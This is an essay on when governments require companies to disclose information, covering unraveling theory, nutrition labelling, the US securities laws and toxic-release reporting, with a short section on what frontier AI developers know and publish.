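# When and why governments require AI developers to disclose information

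## Why companies disclose, or do not, without a law

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty on a company to give specified information to the public or to a government body. For example, listed companies must publish audited accounts, lenders must state the full cost of a loan, and food makers must print the fat and sugar content of what they sell. In the United States, such mandates date back at least to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, where *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the economics of disclosure, begins its history of federal mandates. Before lawmakers intervened, companies had usually decided for themselves what to reveal. Legislators in the European Union and several American states have now placed disclosure mandates on the developers of the most capable AI models. The older cases are the main evidence on when governments impose such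 mandates and whether anyone can predict it.

Voluntary disclosure is information that a company publishes or shares without a legal duty to do so, even if it has signed a non-binding promise to publish. Economists have a precise and rather optimistic theory of how much voluntary disclosure to expect, and much of the argument over mandates concerns the cases where that theory fails.

### Kinds of disclosure

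A public report works only if buyers, investors, journalists and voters notice and understand it. A report to a regulator can include material too sensitive to publish, but it achieves something only if the regulator has the staff and powers to act on it. Routine reports arrive on a schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong, while incident reports notify a government body or the public that a harmful or dangerous event has occurred. American water suppliers must make both kinds of report. A 1974 law required them to notify customers when contamination exceeded federal limits, though they often failed to do so, and since 1999 they have also had to send every customer an annual report on what is in the water.

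*Eighteen Major Cases*, the appendix to Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil's 2007 book on transparency laws, includes the water rules. Another of its cases illustrates a trigger, a dated event such as a disaster, scandal or court case after which lawmakers took up a mandate. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage from restaurant kitchens. County inspectors were already scoring the kitchens, and one month later the county ordered restaurants to post their hygiene grades in the window.

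### Unraveling

Suppose five sellers offer products of quality 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Buyers know these five values but not which seller has which, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Sellers may stay silent but may not lie, and proving quality is free. If all five stay silent, buyers pay the average, 60. The seller with quality 100 can charge 40 more by proving its quality, so it does. The average among the remaining four is 50, so the seller with quality 80 discloses too. Buyers now pay silent sellers 40, so the seller with quality 60 discloses. The last two average 30, so the seller with quality 40 discloses, and buyers know that the one silent seller has quality 20.

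Economists call this process unraveling. Every seller except the worst discloses, because buyers assume that a seller that doesn't disclose has the worst product. The worst seller receives 20 whether or not it discloses. A mandate would add paperwork to this market but change nothing else.

The result does not depend on competition among the five. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a single seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, they can conclude that it is empty. Grossman proved the result by contradiction. If a good seller and a bad seller made the same vague statement and received the same in-between price,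 the good seller would earn less than it could by proving its exact quality, so the vague statement could not have been its best choice. Buyers in this model need no past experience of the seller, only the ability to reason about its motives. Grossman thought this was important for new products, where one firm often has the market to itself and customers know little. Paul Milgrom published a game-theoretic version of the argument, also in 1981.

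The conditions are strict, however. Grossman assumed an effective law against lying and asked what a duty to disclose would add. He also confined this part of the argument to statements that a third party can check after the sale at negligible cost, such as the weight of a diamond, but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Where checking is too expensive, he argued, a warranty can replace disclosure, because a seller who declines to cover the cost of a breakdown gives buyers reason to expect one. This works only if buyers can observe the breakdown and the seller can pay for it, and the seller's ability to pay is doubtful when the possible harm is very large.

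### Where unraveling stops

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result, and theorists have shown what happens when one or another of them fails. Cost is the simplest case. Let quality *q* be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let proof cost an amount *c*. A seller who discloses receives *q* and keeps *q* − *c*. Suppose that every seller below some cut-off *t* stays silent. The average quality of the silent sellers is *t*/2, so buyers pay *t*/2 for an undisclosed product. A seller exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two courses:

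*t* − *c* = *t*/2, and therefore *t* = 2*c*.

Sellers do better by disclosing only if their quality is above 2*c*. With a disclosure cost *c* of 0.15, the cut-off is 0.30, so 30 percent of sellers stay silent and each receives 0.15. A seller of quality 0.25 is underpaid by 0.10, but disclosing would cost 0.15. A seller of quality 0.05 is overpaid by 0.10 and has no reason to disclose. Once *c* reaches 0.5, nobody discloses.

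Boyan Jovanovic, who developed this kind of model in 1982, concluded that it weighs against mandates. If the cost of disclosure is the only reason sellers stay silent, a legal duty makes the silent 30 percent spend 0.15 each just to shift money between sellers and buyers, with no overall gain. The case against mandates is weaker if disclosure also helps buyers make better choices or leads sellers to improve their products.

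Unraveling can also stall when buyers are unsure whether the seller has anything to disclose, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose there are ten sellers, two at each of the five qualities above. One seller in each pair has tested its product and knows the result. The other has not, and cannot prove that it has not. Buyers can no longer assume that a silent seller has a bad result, because half the sellers have no result to disclose. Tested sellers with results of 60, 80 and 100 disclose. Those with 20 and 40 stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them from the untested sellers. Buyers therefore pay about 51 for a silent seller's product, the average of five untested products averaging 60, one of 20 and one of 40.

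Serious accidents are especially easy to hide, because most companies have none in most months and a company that stays silent about one does not stand out. A mandate helps by making concealment an offence, but Dranove and Jin note that a company that must publish whatever it finds may choose to investigate less. Their example is a drug maker that cuts back its studies of side effects.

A seller with a good product may prefer that customers not know its quality, even when proving it is free. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao 2006) models two firms at opposite ends of a street, with buyers who differ in where they live and in how much they value quality beyond an adequate level. For some mixes of buyers, though not in general, proof of quality makes the two firms' products closer substitutes. Customers become more sensitive to price, both firms cut their prices, and both earn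 less. This result helps explain why whole industries fight disclosure mandates. The basic theory has trouble explaining that opposition, because if silence harmed every seller but the worst, most members of a trade association would have little reason to object. American used-car dealers lobbied successfully against federal inspection and disclosure rules in 1976, and the restaurant trade opposed the Los Angeles hygiene grades.

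The argument so far concerns qualities that buyers want for themselves. Suppose instead that the numbers from 20 to 100 measure how well a product protects people who never buy it. Self-interested customers will pay the same for 20 as for 100, so a seller gains nothing by proving a high score and loses nothing by staying silent about a low one. The unraveling in Grossman's argument never begins, however clever the buyers are and however little the proof costs. Customers who care about others, or investors worried about lawsuits, may restore some of the pressure to disclose.

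### The test of nutrition labels

Packaged food in the United States nearly met the theory's conditions. From 1973, federal policy allowed manufacturers to state the fat content of their products by type, but nutrition labels remained optional for most foods. Labels were cheap to print, and regulators could check them. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which took full effect in 1994, made labels compulsory on most processed food, so researchers could compare the same kind of product under optional and compulsory labeling.

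*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios 2000) combined nutrition labels with supermarket scanner data to study salad dressing sales before and after labels became mandatory. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the higher-fat dressings did not. This pattern fits unraveling, but the process was far from complete. The unlabelled dressings still differed widely in fat content, and those with the most fat lost a significant share of their sales once the law required labels. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings, the new labels would not have reduced those sales.

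The study shows that unraveling was incomplete more clearly than it shows why. Even a modest disclosure cost would leave a mixed group of silent sellers, the worst of whom would suffer under a mandate. But Mathios regarded labelling as credible and low-cost, which suggests that the cause lay with buyers. In *Nutrition Labeling in the Food-Away-From-Home Sector*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Variyam (2005) suggested that buyers may not know what "the worst" would be when a label is missing. A shopper who sees no fibre content on a packet can assume zero, but fat and salt have no natural upper bound. Fat, sugar and salt also make food taste good, so a maker who advertises their absence may put customers off.

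Evidence from other foods also suggests that voluntary labelling tends to remain incomplete. Researchers cited by Variyam followed 33 product categories between 1992 and 1999 and concluded that before the act, companies' own incentives had not generally produced reliable and consistent information. In 1994, the Department of Agriculture left labelling of raw meat and poultry voluntary but announced that it would consider a mandate if participation stayed below 60 percent. Despite this clear warning, participation was only 58 percent in 1996 and 55 percent in 1999. The department began work on a compulsory rule in 2000.

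Jones, Maganja and colleagues found in *Voluntary versus mandatory food labels, Australia* (2024) that the voluntary health-star label was on 39 percent of eligible products in 2023, down from a peak of 42 percent two years earlier. Country-of-origin labels, which were mostly mandatory, had reached 93 percent. In food categories where the origin label was optional, however, only 48 percent of products had it.

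The American act grew out of concern about misleading health claims on food rather than a single disaster. In the mid-1980s, food companies began to advertise links between their products and lower risks of disease, after Kellogg promoted a bran cereal with statements from the National Cancer Institute and regulators did not stop it. Concern grew with the number of claims. Consumer groups, the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association presented labels as a public health measure, and two members of Congress, Henry Waxman and Howard Metzenbaum, took up the bill. According to *Eighteen Major Cases*, the food industry supported it because some companies expected to profit from selling healthier products and because a national rule was preferable to conflicting state requirements. The prospect of preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject, can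 lead an industry to support regulation it had opposed. Congress also accommodated powerful interests by exempting restaurants, fresh meat and seafood, deli items and dietary supplements. Together with other exemptions, these left out nearly half of consumers' food purchases.

### The case for a mandate and the case against

A mandate can make information comparable, which a voluntary system rarely does, since each company prefers the measure that makes it look best. The 1990 nutrition labelling act fixed the list of nutrients, the format and the serving sizes, so that shoppers could compare products. The annual water reports had no common units or format, so residents could not use them to compare one city's supply with another's. A legal duty can also make information credible, because the government can impose sanctions that a company cannot impose on itself. Under the act, the Food and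 Drug Administration may remove an inaccurately labelled product from the market.

Some disclosure mandates have improved products as well as helping customers choose among them. Dranove and Jin report that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell 20 percent after Los Angeles restaurants began posting hygiene grades, largely because kitchens became cleaner and to a lesser degree because diners moved to cleaner restaurants. In Massachusetts, larger water utilities that had to mail their water-quality reports to customers cut violations by 30 to 44 percent.

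The theory implies that, without a law, companies will probably stay silent about harm to outsiders, but requiring disclosure may not cure that harm. Customers who would not pay for other people's safety without a label may not pay for it with one. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff, three economists at the Department of Agriculture, reached a similar view of food in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* They judged mandatory labels usually better at informing buyers than at addressing environmental or health effects on others. Where outsiders bear the harm, the readers whose response matters are more likely to be regulators, courts, neighbours and journalists than customers.

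One argument against a mandate is its cost, which falls unevenly across companies. Changing about 250,000 food labels cost American companies between $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion, or roughly $5,600 to $9,200 a label, according to research reported in Progressive Grocer's *Study: Nutrition Labels Can Hurt Food Industry Competition*. *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies* found that large firms had the advantage in responding. Abaluck (2012) estimated that the labeling law was worth $25 to $40 a year to each person who used the labels. If 92 million people used them, the benefit at $25 each would match even the higher cost estimate within a year, although that comparison leaves out any harm to competition.

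Disclosure can also expose trade secrets. A report that helps rivals copy a product has the same effect as a high *c* in the model above, and the loss may be greatest for the company with the most to copy. Lawmakers can reduce this loss by asking for results rather than methods, as a nutrition label gives the fat content but not the recipe, or by having companies send the sensitive parts only to a regulator.

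Companies may disclose information that few people use. When the US government published ratings of health insurance plans for its retired employees, the ratings led only 0.7 percent of them to choose a different plan. Dranove and Jin cite an estimate that the information was worth about $160 a year to each of those people, and $1.11 a year averaged over all the retirees. Companies may also focus on the published measure and neglect the quality it is meant to represent. After a federal programme published selected quality scores for nursing homes, care deteriorated in the areas that the scores left out and did not improve significantly in the areas they covered.

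A rule can remove useful information. Before 1990, nearly all cooking oils had nutrition labels, and their makers competed openly on which oil was better for the heart. Rules under a new labelling act then barred health claims for any food above a set fat content, which included every cooking oil because oil is all fat. Mathios's *The Importance of Nutrition Labeling and Health Claim Regulation on Product Choice* found that shoppers then moved towards oils with more saturated fat. The study used seven weeks of sales data from 20 supermarkets in one New York chain between 1992 and 1994, and did not measure whether shoppers used more or less oil overall.

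Whether a mandate's benefits exceed its costs varies from case to case, depending on whether someone is able and willing to act on the information and on what companies would have revealed anyway. Lawmakers do not choose mandates on this basis alone, because the costs fall on a few well-organised sellers while the benefits are spread thinly over millions of people.

### What frontier developers know

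A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often define it by a training-compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a legal duty applies. The companies that train these models, called frontier developers, know things that outsiders cannot learn by using the product: what data and how much computation went into a model, which dangerous abilities they tested for and which tests they skipped, what the model can do with its safeguards removed, how capable their unreleased models are, and how often a model has misbehaved or an intruder has got into their systems. Outsiders see mostly what developers choose or are obliged to publish, and independent transparency scores are based on little else. These publications include system cards, also called model cards, which are released with a model and describe its tests,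 risks and safeguards. They also include safety frameworks, which state which severe risks the developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set levels. Customers can judge for themselves whether a model writes good code, so developers have good reason to publish their scores on that kind of quality. Unraveling, in which companies disclose because silence would be taken as a bad sign, is much less likely for severe risks. Outsiders may not know whether a test took place, the details may help rivals or attackers, and many of the people at risk are not customers. Confidential reports to a regulator would keep those details from rivals and attackers, but the public would have to trust the regulator to read the reports and act on them.

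## US company accounts and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934

Shareholders, too, depend on facts that only insiders know. Unraveling should work for company accounts if it works anywhere, because investors want the information for their own profit, an auditor can check it, and a company that hopes to sell more shares has good reason to please investors. In the 1920s, many US companies published accounts although no federal law required it. Others refused, and economists still disagree about how much the laws of 1933 and 1934 helped.

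### Before the crash

The New York Stock Exchange first called on companies to disclose their financial condition in 1869. *Early Mandatory Disclosure Regulations* (Hilke, 1984) traces how its demands grew. From 1900, the exchange negotiated disclosure terms with companies one by one. In 1910, it closed the department that traded unlisted shares, and most of the companies traded there then applied for a listing. It asked for more detailed accounts in 1926 and, by Hilke's chronology, for outside audits in 1928.

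Governments also required disclosure before 1933. In 1911 Kansas adopted a "blue sky" law, as state securities laws are usually called, and many states followed. Hilke found that by 1920 these laws together required nearly everything that the federal act of 1933 would require of a company selling new securities. From 1920, railroads had to file a public annual report with their federal regulator, on a form that covered 591 aspects of their operations and finances.

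These rules left gaps. New York was among the states without a disclosure law. The New York exchange could raise its standards only as fast as its listed companies would agree to, according to *Accounting Aspects of the Securities Act*, and most of the 35 other American exchanges were less concerned about accounting or too weak to improve it. When the New York exchange asked for quarterly earnings, some companies replied that their trade was seasonal and the figures would mislead investors, while others objected that the figures were too easy to manipulate, according to *The Work of the Stock Exchange*.

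Before the 1934 act, 62 percent of the companies on the New York exchange disclosed their sales, a figure associated with the accounting scholar George Benston, who thought voluntary disclosure could be sufficient. Audits were more common. In *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) studied several decades of annual reports and found that most public companies had auditors before the law required them, and already chose them for independence and competence. The wording of audit statements changed around 1934, but Bourveau and colleagues credit that mainly to a private-sector effort to standardise them. That effort was under way before Congress acted. In January 1933 an official of the exchange submitted the accountants' proposals as evidence at a Senate hearing, as the American Institute of Accountants (1934) noted when it published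 them.

### From the crash to the two acts

The stock market crashed in October 1929, and by 1932 the shares listed in New York had lost 83 percent of their value. The Senate banking committee then held what are still called the Pecora hearings, after Ferdinand Pecora, its chief counsel from January 1933. According to *Eighteen Major Cases*, the hearings exposed overstated profits, insider trading and hidden arrangements at banks including J.P. Morgan and National City. Franklin Roosevelt, who became president in March 1933, took up the cause of exposing financial practices to the public. Congress passed the Securities Act that May, more than three and a half years after the crash. The losses alone had not led Congress to require disclosure; it acted after the hearings had connected them with concealment and the election had brought in a president who wanted a law.

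The Securities Act covered new issues. A company selling securities to the public had to file a statement describing its business, assets, debts and profits, its directors and largest shareholders, what it would do with the money, and what it was paying underwriters and promoters. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 dealt with trading after the sale and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies listed on an exchange now had four duties:

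- to register their securities with the SEC, with detailed financial information;
- to file regular financial reports and report important events as they occurred;
- to tell shareholders about directors' qualifications and pay before a vote;
- to report the holdings and trades of directors, officers and large shareholders.

Congress could have gone further and had federal officials judge whether each security was a fair investment, as some state laws did. *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market* (Sommer, 1973), a speech by an SEC commissioner, explains that this would have put the government in the uncomfortable position of vouching for the securities companies sold. English company law offered a model based on disclosure, which left the decision to investors. William Douglas, then a law professor and later chairman of the SEC, doubted that disclosure would help the people who most needed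 help. He thought they lacked the training to use a balance sheet, or were too intent on a quick profit to care what was in it.

Disclosure was also easier to pass, though it still took concessions. Fung, Graham and Weil (2002) report in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that, because of opposition from business and investment banks, the 1933 act exempted railroad securities, issues sold within a single state and all existing stock, and left companies wide discretion over how to present their figures. The railroad exemption mattered little, since railroads already reported elsewhere. A more serious gap was that a company had no federal duty to report anything, however large it was, if its shares traded "over the counter" (through dealers rather than on an exchange) and it had made no substantial public offering since 1936.

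### The dispute over the evidence

For thirty years hardly anyone tested whether the mandate had worked, which the Chicago economist George Stigler thought was a scandal. His *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964) tracked the prices of the larger new issues of industrial shares from 1923 to 1928 and from 1949 to 1955, measuring each over five years relative to the market. A share that rose 50 percent while the market rose 68.5 percent counted as a loss of about 11 percent. If companies had been overcharging ignorant buyers before the SEC existed, new shares should have done better in the later period.

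In the figures Stigler first published, the average new share had fallen after one year to 81.9 percent of its issue price in the earlier period and 81.6 percent in the later one. After three years, the averages were 56.2 and 72.6 percent. Stigler attributed most of that three-year gap to the many companies that issued shares in 1928, just before the Depression, and concluded that investors had gained little. The economists Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected errors in his figures and found that the later issues did better in all five years. According to Seligman, a historian of the SEC, the later issues did better in four of the five years in Stigler's own recalculation, but some of these differences were not statistically significant.

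New shares also became less risky, which was a clearer change. The standard deviation of their first-year results fell from 43.7 to 23.9 percentage points. Friend and Herman thought buyers faced fewer surprises because they knew more at the start. Stigler thought the SEC had kept young companies out of the market. In his count, firms less than three years old made 38 of 53 share issues from 1923 to 1927, but only 6 of 26 from 1949 to 1954. Both explanations fit the figures, and a comparison of two periods separated by a depression and a world war cannot decide between them. Stigler also did not match the shares for risk.

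Hilke raised a more fundamental objection. State laws and exchange rules already required so much disclosure in the 1920s that Stigler was comparing one set of mandates with another. His results might mean that mandates have no effect, or that the earlier ones had already produced the benefits. They are better evidence about what the SEC added than about whether investors need a mandate at all.

Benston's 1973 article avoided the long gap between periods. He compared companies on the New York exchange that had published their sales before the 1934 act with those that the act forced to start, and found no measurable benefit to investors. He also examined how share prices moved around the filing of annual reports with the SEC. Sommer answered that nobody expected prices to jump on the filing date, because companies had announced their earnings weeks before. He argued that the later report was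 valuable because executives who knew they would have to file it, and could be liable for errors, were more careful about the first announcement. If the new penalties made every listed company's figures more trustworthy, both of Benston's groups would have gained, and comparing them would not show the benefit.

Sommer also objected that Benston had looked at only one exchange and one of many required reports. Sommer could not say how much fraud the law had prevented, but he gave an example of the effect of disclosure rules. When a lawyer for the underwriters of a planned Penn Central bond issue insisted on full disclosure, the company cancelled the issue, and investors probably avoided losing millions more in a failing railroad.

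Later studies of the 1930s have not settled the matter. A 1983 study found that the Securities Act reduced shareholder value, though its sample was small. A 1989 study found that investors made smaller errors in pricing new issues after the act. Binz and Graham (2020) concluded in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* that the 1934 act made earnings reports more informative to investors. That benefit still has to be weighed against the cost of producing the information.

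### The over-the-counter companies

The gap in the 1934 act eventually gave economists a better test. The SEC (1950) reminded Congress that it had proposed closing the gap in 1946, and a senator's 1949 bill to do so lapsed when the Korean War took priority. Congress took up the matter seriously only after April 1963, when the SEC began to publish a large study of the securities markets that Congress had commissioned. In the study's sample of over-the-counter companies, more than a quarter had given shareholders no financial report in the year studied. When companies asked shareholders to vote for directors, 95 percent of the requests left out what managers were paid.

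Many of these companies seemed large enough to list on an exchange, and contemporaries widely believed that they stayed unlisted to avoid disclosure. In theory, unraveling should have made avoiding disclosure expensive, because investors would assume the worst about companies that stayed silent. The Senate passed a bill in July 1963. The House held it up for months over size limits and exemptions for banks and insurers, while the national manufacturers' association and the Chamber of Commerce lobbied against it. The president of the American Stock Exchange estimated that most companies would pay only $1,500 to $3,000 a year to comply, and Congress seems to have believed him. President Johnson signed the law in August 1964. It extended the four duties to over-the-counter companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders. The shareholder minimum later fell to 500.

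Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, reconstructed the weekly prices of 1,196 over-the-counter securities from old copies of *Barron's*. They reasoned that investors pay less for a share if they expect managers to divert profits into excessive pay, insider trading or wasteful acquisitions. A law that unexpectedly reduces this diversion raises the share price once. Later buyers pay the higher price and earn an ordinary return, so any gain has to appear around the time of the law.

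The sample included 240 companies that had filed no annual reports with the SEC and now faced all four duties. Their shares beat those of similar listed companies by 11.5 to 22.1 percent between January 1963, before serious debate on the law, and November 1965, by which time most of them had registered. These figures include standard adjustments for market movements and types of share. Greenstone and colleagues found no significant difference over the next 58 weeks, when little new information about the law emerged. That makes it less likely that the earlier gain came from a general rise in over-the-counter shares during the decade. Without the adjustments, though, the gain in the first period was not statistically significant.

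A second test, which did not depend on them, used the fact that companies had different financial years and so registered at different times. In the ten weeks around the news that a company had complied, its shares gained about 3.5 percent more than those of comparable listed companies. The 738 companies that had already been filing accounts, and now had to add only the reports on directors and insiders, gained just as much when they complied, so published accounts alone cannot explain the gain. Over the whole period, however, the companies new to all four duties did better than those that already filed accounts, which suggests that the accounts mattered too.

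This is stronger evidence than Stigler's or Benston's, because unaffected companies traded at the same time and some of the affected ones previously had no federal reporting duty. It shows that shareholders gained, but not that society as a whole did, because part of the gain may have been a transfer from managers. Greenstone and colleagues say they cannot tell how much.

The result may also depend on company size. When regulators imposed the same duties on much smaller over-the-counter companies in 1999, a large fraction gave up their place on the market rather than comply, and this decision was associated with a 6 to 25 percent fall in their value. Those companies were worth about $9 million on average, compared with about $280 million for the companies newly subject to all four duties in 1964 (both in 2005 dollars).

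### How the rules grew

Most later extensions of the disclosure rules followed a scandal or a crash. During the 1960s, conglomerates bought up other companies and used flexible accounting to report instant growth in earnings, and their shares then collapsed. Congress responded with the Williams Act of 1968, which required disclosure of large cash takeover bids, and the SEC made companies report results by line of business. After 160 brokerages failed, Congress required new disclosures from brokers in 1970. Congress widened the rules again in 1977, after news of bribes and illegal campaign contributions by executives.

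Congress authorised the SEC to set accounting standards in 1934, but the commission left the job to the accountants, and companies did not have to say which accounting policies they used until 1963. A stronger standard-setting body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, replaced the accounting profession's own body only after a 35 percent fall in the Dow Jones average in 1969 and 1970 drove investors from the market.

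Companies had argued that the line-of-business rule was unnecessary because more and more of them were publishing such figures voluntarily. The breakdown was still optional in the annual reports sent to shareholders. Sommer reported that of 70 companies that gave one to the SEC, only 45 also gave one to shareholders, and the two were similar in only 33 cases.

Fung and colleagues argue that these rules have survived between crises because many users of company accounts are organisations. The people who benefit from a mandate are usually scattered, so well-organised companies might be expected to weaken it once public anger fades. In finance, however, large investment funds and stock analysts need accurate figures for their work, exchanges need investors to trust the market, and accountants have professional reputations to protect. Some companies with strong accounts also come to favour tougher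 rules. In the 1970s, when academic criticism of mandatory disclosure was at its height, the SEC appointed a committee under Sommer to examine the mandate's costs and benefits, and the system stayed in place.

Auditors and analysts do not always push for openness. In the 1990s the large accounting firms earned heavy consulting fees from the companies they audited and helped some of them get around the rules, while analysts' pay began to depend on winning business for their banks. Enron, an energy trader with a market value of $77 billion, collapsed within months in 2001 after investigators uncovered losses hidden in off-balance-sheet partnerships, and WorldCom followed. In July 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board to oversee auditors, limited the consulting they could sell to audit clients and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. Its most disputed provision made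 managers responsible for internal controls over financial reporting. According to *Eighteen Major Cases*, the controversy was about cost, which rose as outside auditors turned the provision into new demands on the companies that paid them.

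## Toxic chemical releases and the US law of 1986

Investors read company accounts to decide what to do with their own money, but people who live beside a chemical plant usually buy nothing from it. The plant's customers can judge a solvent or a pesticide without knowing what the plant released into the air. A plant that published its emissions in 1980 would therefore have gained few sales and given neighbours, journalists and regulators grounds for complaint.

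The economist Ronald Coase showed that a polluter and its neighbours can bargain their way to an arrangement that leaves both better off, provided that bargaining takes little time and money. *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, another chapter of Fung, Graham and Weil's 2007 book, points out that both sides must first know about the pollution. Residents of Bridesburg, an industrial neighbourhood of Philadelphia, could neither see nor smell many of the chemicals in their air. Their cancer death rate was twice the national rate, according to the Public Interest Law Center, a legal group that campaigned on their behalf, though that figure alone does not show what caused the deaths.

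The federal government knew little more than the residents did. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) reports that by 1986 federal regulators had completed testing rules for only 26 existing chemicals. In the mid-1980s the National Research Council concluded that the country had no coherent picture of how the main toxic chemicals moved through its air, water and land.

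### Campaigns before Bhopal

Workers organised first. A federal survey in 1972 found that about 25 million of them, one in four, might be exposed to hazardous substances, often without their employers knowing. Unions already represented many of these workers, whereas people living near factories had no standing organisation. In 1979 unions, environmentalists and residents formed the Delaware Valley Toxics Coalition in Philadelphia, which campaigned for both workers and residents.

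Philadelphia passed its right-to-know ordinance in January 1981, although many business leaders opposed it. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Philadelphia Worker and Community Right-to-Know Act*, employers that used any of 450 substances had to file safety data sheets with city agencies, which made them available to the public on request. The ordinance covered another 99 chemicals only if they escaped from the workplace. New Jersey, the second-largest chemical manufacturing state, followed in 1983 with a law that required employers to report the toxic substances they used, stored or released. About 18 states and 30 localities adopted some kind of right-to-know law after Philadelphia's, according to the Public Interest Law Center's *Community Right to Know*.

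The Carter administration proposed a broad rule on workplace chemicals in 1981, but the Reagan administration was more hostile to the idea. Unions then campaigned for state laws. Once these laws began to differ, industry groups came to support a single federal standard, and the government adopted one in 1983. *Eighteen Major Cases* recounts that the standard covered only manufacturers and preempted some stronger state laws, so the steelworkers' union and the consumer group Public Citizen challenged it in court. In 1985, a federal appeals court ordered the government to extend the standard to other industries.

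This rule required employers to inform workers about the chemicals they handled, but not to inform neighbours about the chemicals that left the site. By the end of 1984, the United States had a federal requirement to inform workers, scattered state and city requirements to inform residents, and no national count of pollution.

### Bhopal and the votes in Congress

In December 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed more than 2,000 people nearby and injured more than 100,000, according to *Eighteen Major Cases*; other counts of the dead are higher. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. In August 1985 a leak at Union Carbide's own plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to hospital, which made it harder to treat Bhopal as a foreign problem.

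Congress was already working on a bill to renew Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste dumps. The House version included a duty to inform the public about the location and release of some 400 extremely toxic chemicals. On 10 December 1985 two Democrats, Bob Edgar and Gerry Sikorski, proposed extending this duty to routine emissions that threaten health over the long term. The Los Angeles Times' *The House : Superfund Financing* reported Edgar's argument that people living near factories deserved to know about chemicals with tragic long-term effects. John Dingell, a fellow Democrat, warned that the duty would apply even to neighbourhood hairdressers. The amendment passed by 212 votes to 211.

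On the same day, the House voted 261 to 162 against letting people injured by toxic waste sue for damages in federal court, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1985 Scorecard Vote*. Disclosure was a milder demand than liability, which may be why it passed, though narrowly.

In the Senate, the main negotiators were Robert Stafford, a moderate Republican who chaired the environment committee, and the Democrats Frank Lautenberg and Lloyd Bentsen. Graham and Miller credit much of the idea to people who worked behind the scenes. David Sarokin and Warren Muir, who worked with the research group INFORM, explained to congressional staff why the data mattered, and Ronald Outen, a committee staff member, helped draft the proposal as legislation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and most environmental groups took little interest. The agency saw the proposal as more paperwork, and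 the groups thought it was weak compared with pollution limits backed by penalties.

Manufacturers won several concessions. The final text limited the reporting duty to manufacturing companies and a list of chemicals, let companies estimate their releases, and did not make them report how much of each chemical they used. President Reagan signed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, as one title of the Superfund law, on 17 October 1986, 22 months after the Bhopal disaster.

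The accident, a sudden release of poison gas, explains why the act required evacuation plans, prompt warnings and a record of what each plant stores. It does not obviously explain why factories had to count the pounds of solvent they lawfully discharge in an ordinary year, an idea that came from the earlier campaigns. Congress made the list of chemicals by combining the lists that officials in New Jersey and Maryland had drawn up for their own purposes.

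The Bhopal disaster created public alarm and a deadline. The League of Conservation Voters, which grades members of Congress on their environmental votes, cited the outcry over the disaster to justify the Edgar-Sikorski amendment. The amendment passed by one vote, so it would probably have failed in a year without such an outcry, though almost anything could have changed so close a result. States would probably have passed more laws even without Bhopal, because such laws were already spreading before the accident. It is much less certain that Congress would have created a national public database.

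### What factories must report

Section 313 of the act created the Toxics Release Inventory, an annual public record of toxic releases from individual factories. The law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms*, originally applied to manufacturing sites with at least ten full-time employees. A site must report any listed chemical that it uses in amounts above 10,000 pounds a year. For chemicals it makes or processes, the threshold was 75,000 pounds for the first reports and fell in two steps to 25,000 pounds, which gave smaller operations time to prepare.

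By 1 July each year, the site sends a form to the EPA and to the state for each listed chemical. The form gives the amount that entered the air, water and land during the previous calendar year, the methods of waste treatment and how well they usually work, and a broad range for the largest quantity on the site. The EPA must put the results in a computer database open to anyone. This requirement was unusual in 1986, and it later made the inventory far easier to use than paper files in a government office.

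The checks on these reports are weaker than those on company accounts, which an outside auditor examines. A senior company official must certify that the report is accurate and complete, but the act does not require new measurements. The company may use data it already has, or "reasonable estimates" where it has none. The EPA reviews the quality of submissions and processes corrections. Outside groups can also sue. The Public Interest Law Center filed six complaints against Philadelphia companies that had under-reported or had not filed, and all the companies settled or accepted court-approved agreements with little resistance.

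### The first figures

The EPA published the first reports, which covered 1987, in June 1989. In 1985 Congressman Henry Waxman had estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. By his account, industry denounced the figure as paranoia. Factories reported releasing 2.7 billion pounds in 1987, about 34 times his estimate. Many executives had never seen a total for their own company, because nobody had made them add up the figures from all their plants.

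Before the first reports came out, executives of several large firms promised to cut their releases by as much as 90 percent, according to *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*. They apparently expected bad publicity.

Investors also reacted to the first release of the inventory's data. In an event study, *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) compared each company's share return that day with the return predicted from the wider market's movement, and treated the difference as the effect of the news. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value, a statistically significant amount. Like the shoppers in Mathios's study of salad dressings, investors had apparently not assumed the worst about companies that kept quiet. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that had reported higher figures.

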